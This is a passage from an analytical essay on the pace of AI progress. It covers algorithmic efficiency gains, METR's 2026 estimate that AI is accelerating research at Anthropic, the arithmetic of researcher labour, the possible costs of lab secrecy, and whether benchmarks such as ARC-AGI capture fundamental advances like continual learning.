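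The division is not clean, because some methods bring larger gains at larger scale. Suppose a new method needs only C^0.9 units of compute where the old one needed C. It saves a factor of 4 when C is a million and a factor of 10 when C is ten billion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the Transformer's advantage over the recurrent networks it replaced grows with scale, while the gains from many other improvements do not. In small experiments, the improvements they tested gave a combined efficiency gain of less than tenfold. After allowing for scale, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, most of it from the switch to the Transformer.

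A researcher with few chips would therefore have seen only a small part of the Transformer's value. The finding also complicates any claim that recent progress came from spending rather than ideas, since the spending made one old idea far more valuable.

### How much of the gain was public?

The largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues identified came from the Transformer, which Google published in full. DeepMind also published its correction to the rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data. So the big improvements in training efficiency up to 2023 were mostly public.

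But a study of known methods can't measure the effect of unpublished ones. Earlier work estimated the total gain over the same years at about 22,000 times, roughly three times what Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Secret methods could account for part of the difference, as could better training data and error in the larger figure. Even if secret methods accounted for all of it, they would make up only about 12 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

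That result is of little use for judging the years since. Epoch's faster trend begins with reasoning models. OpenAI kept the method for training them secret, and DeepSeek later made it public. The scores can't show how much of the later progress, even at the closed labs, drew on DeepSeek's paper.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR took no payment for the study, which occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

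METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period included the first reasoning models, so the new speed-up is in addition to most of the acceleration Epoch found. METR based its published estimate on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
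| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. Including newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. On Epoch's index of public models, the frontier since September 2024 still fits a straight line.

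Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. If those figures are right, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

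Few forecasters expected this so soon. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. A doubling at one company is less than a tripling, but it came three years before 2029.

### What AI research help does to a count of researchers

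Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must speed up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Suppose compute and better methods each contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute means that methods must contribute three units, so they have to improve three times as fast. Discovering methods also takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the sense that

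rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute),

then tripling the rate with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for this step is 4 to 9 times. Each further improvement is also harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, which leads Cotra to a rough guess of 10 times. METR (2026) had guessed in a July note that about 3.5 times would be enough to double research and development overall.

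Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain, but people are poor judges of this. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had made their tasks take 19 percent longer. METR (2026) thought that AI was probably speeding up programmers by early 2026, though its new data were too weak to show by how much. The calculation is also sensitive to METR's main estimate. If progress sped up by 1.4 times instead of 1.9, methods would need to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour would need to rise only about threefold.

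Even a threefold gain changes how one should read the hiring figures. If a lab moves 200 of its 1,000 researchers to product work, its rate of discovery falls by about 11 percent under the same formula. A threefold gain in everyone's effective labour raises that rate by 73 percent, and a tenfold gain more than triples it, so the lab would discover far more than before even with fewer researchers.

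It would still discover 11 percent less than if it had kept all 1,000 researchers. If AI multiplies the work of each researcher, moving people to products reduces discoveries by the same proportion as before, and by more in absolute terms. The loss shrinks only if AI systems can replace the people who moved, in which case the compute set aside for research matters more than the number of researchers. Product revenue then helps research more directly than it used to, because it can buy chips to do the research, although serving customers also takes chips.

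AI may help some kinds of research more than others. METR's figure concerns well-specified tasks, and an automated researcher can most easily pursue a measurable goal, such as lowering a language model's loss. It is harder to automate choosing an unfamiliar direction and sticking with it through a year of bad results. If AI assistance is uneven in this way, it would strengthen the existing tendency to improve the dominant method. The published part of METR's assessment does not test this.

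Universities are also at a new disadvantage because the best research tools are now models that the labs have not released. A published paper on training methods would not let academics use these models.

### Faster than what?

None of these measures shows how fast capabilities would have advanced if companies had published and explored more. Revenue, spending and compute all rose while the labs became more secretive, so the extra money could have hidden a substantial loss of ideas. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026).

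Such a loss could be hard to notice. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, but methods would improve fourfold if labs were more open. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year instead of 16-fold. Either rate would look like extraordinary progress, so someone who saw only the 12-fold growth would have no reason to suspect a loss. After three years, effective compute would have grown 1,728-fold instead of 4,096-fold, putting the field a little under four months behind. That delay is shorter than the gap between some product launches, even though losing a quarter of the yearly improvement in methods is a large loss to research.

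With the invented figures, if methods had stopped improving altogether, effective compute would have grown only fourfold a year, and after three years the field would be a year and a half behind the open world. Slower improvement of current methods therefore can't by itself explain a claimed five-year delay from secrecy and product work. There would have to be another reason, such as a much better approach that nobody has found.

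Comparing open and closed developers doesn't show how fast AI would have advanced with more open publication either. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, scored 157.3 on Epoch's index in July 2026, above the best public score of February but below that of March. This lag of about five months doesn't show that secrecy does a lab no harm, because Moonshot probably had less compute than OpenAI, and it could learn from rivals' products while they could learn from the models it had released. The comparison also covers only one company, whereas the argument is about the whole field.

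Fast progress since 2023 rules out some versions of the complaint about closed publication, such as a prediction that it would soon halt frontier progress.

### Do benchmarks favour the dominant method?

François Chollet could reply that all this measures progress along the off-ramp. He could argue that companies choose training problems that resemble the tests, investors reward high scores, and a new approach that starts out worse on every test looks like a failure. The figures partly support this. The acceleration is clearest where computers can check the answers, and even GPT-6 Astra's record is uneven, with 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

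Results on ordinary work are also less impressive than the scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Faisal reports that no model in METR's November tests reached the required standard on work that depended on judgement.

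Chollet gave each of his ARC puzzles, first published in 2019, a new rule so that remembering earlier answers would not help much. The solver sees a few examples of a pattern in coloured grids and must produce the next one. Ordinary language models did badly for years, and GPT-4o solved about 5 percent. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 76 percent, or 88 percent with far more compute. Chollet accepted that this was a real advance, and in 2025 he cut his forecast for AGI from about ten years away to about five, because models had begun to adapt to new problems.

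That revision is hard to reconcile with Chollet's earlier estimate of the delay. If AGI was due around 2030 and OpenAI had delayed it by five to ten years, it would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025. Chollet blamed the delay on ChatGPT and on OpenAI's decision to stop describing how it trained its models, but both came after 2020. He could resolve the conflict by shortening the delay, or by arguing that reasoning models are a new idea rather than a continuation of earlier language models. The second argument is reasonable, since he had criticised language models that only recall patterns. But researchers at a company selling a chatbot found that idea, and they built it on a language model.

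The newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so a test that Chollet built to expose the limits of the dominant method no longer exposes any. OpenAI ran Astra with software that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in its comparison had run under less favourable conditions, as MindStudio points out. The gap between Astra and those models is therefore partly due to the set-up. The ARC Prize team, which runs the test, called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it did not prove general intelligence.

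Continual learning is a better example for those who think benchmarks miss fundamental advances. Jerry Tworek wanted to work on it when he left OpenAI. ARC-AGI-3 requires players to learn during a game, but not to build on that knowledge over months of different work. Each METR task starts afresh and matches what a newcomer could do, so a model that improved steadily over its first year of work would score little higher for it. Most tests in Epoch's index have the same limitation.

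High scores in late 2026 therefore don't show how far continual learning has advanced. Hong's results are consistent with models still learning too little from working in one organisation, but poor judgement or missing background information could also explain them. A fairer test would give a model and a new employee the same job for several months and compare how much each improved. If the model kept repeating mistakes that the employee had stopped making, Tworek's complaint that every lab was working on the same thing would be much stronger than the indices suggest.
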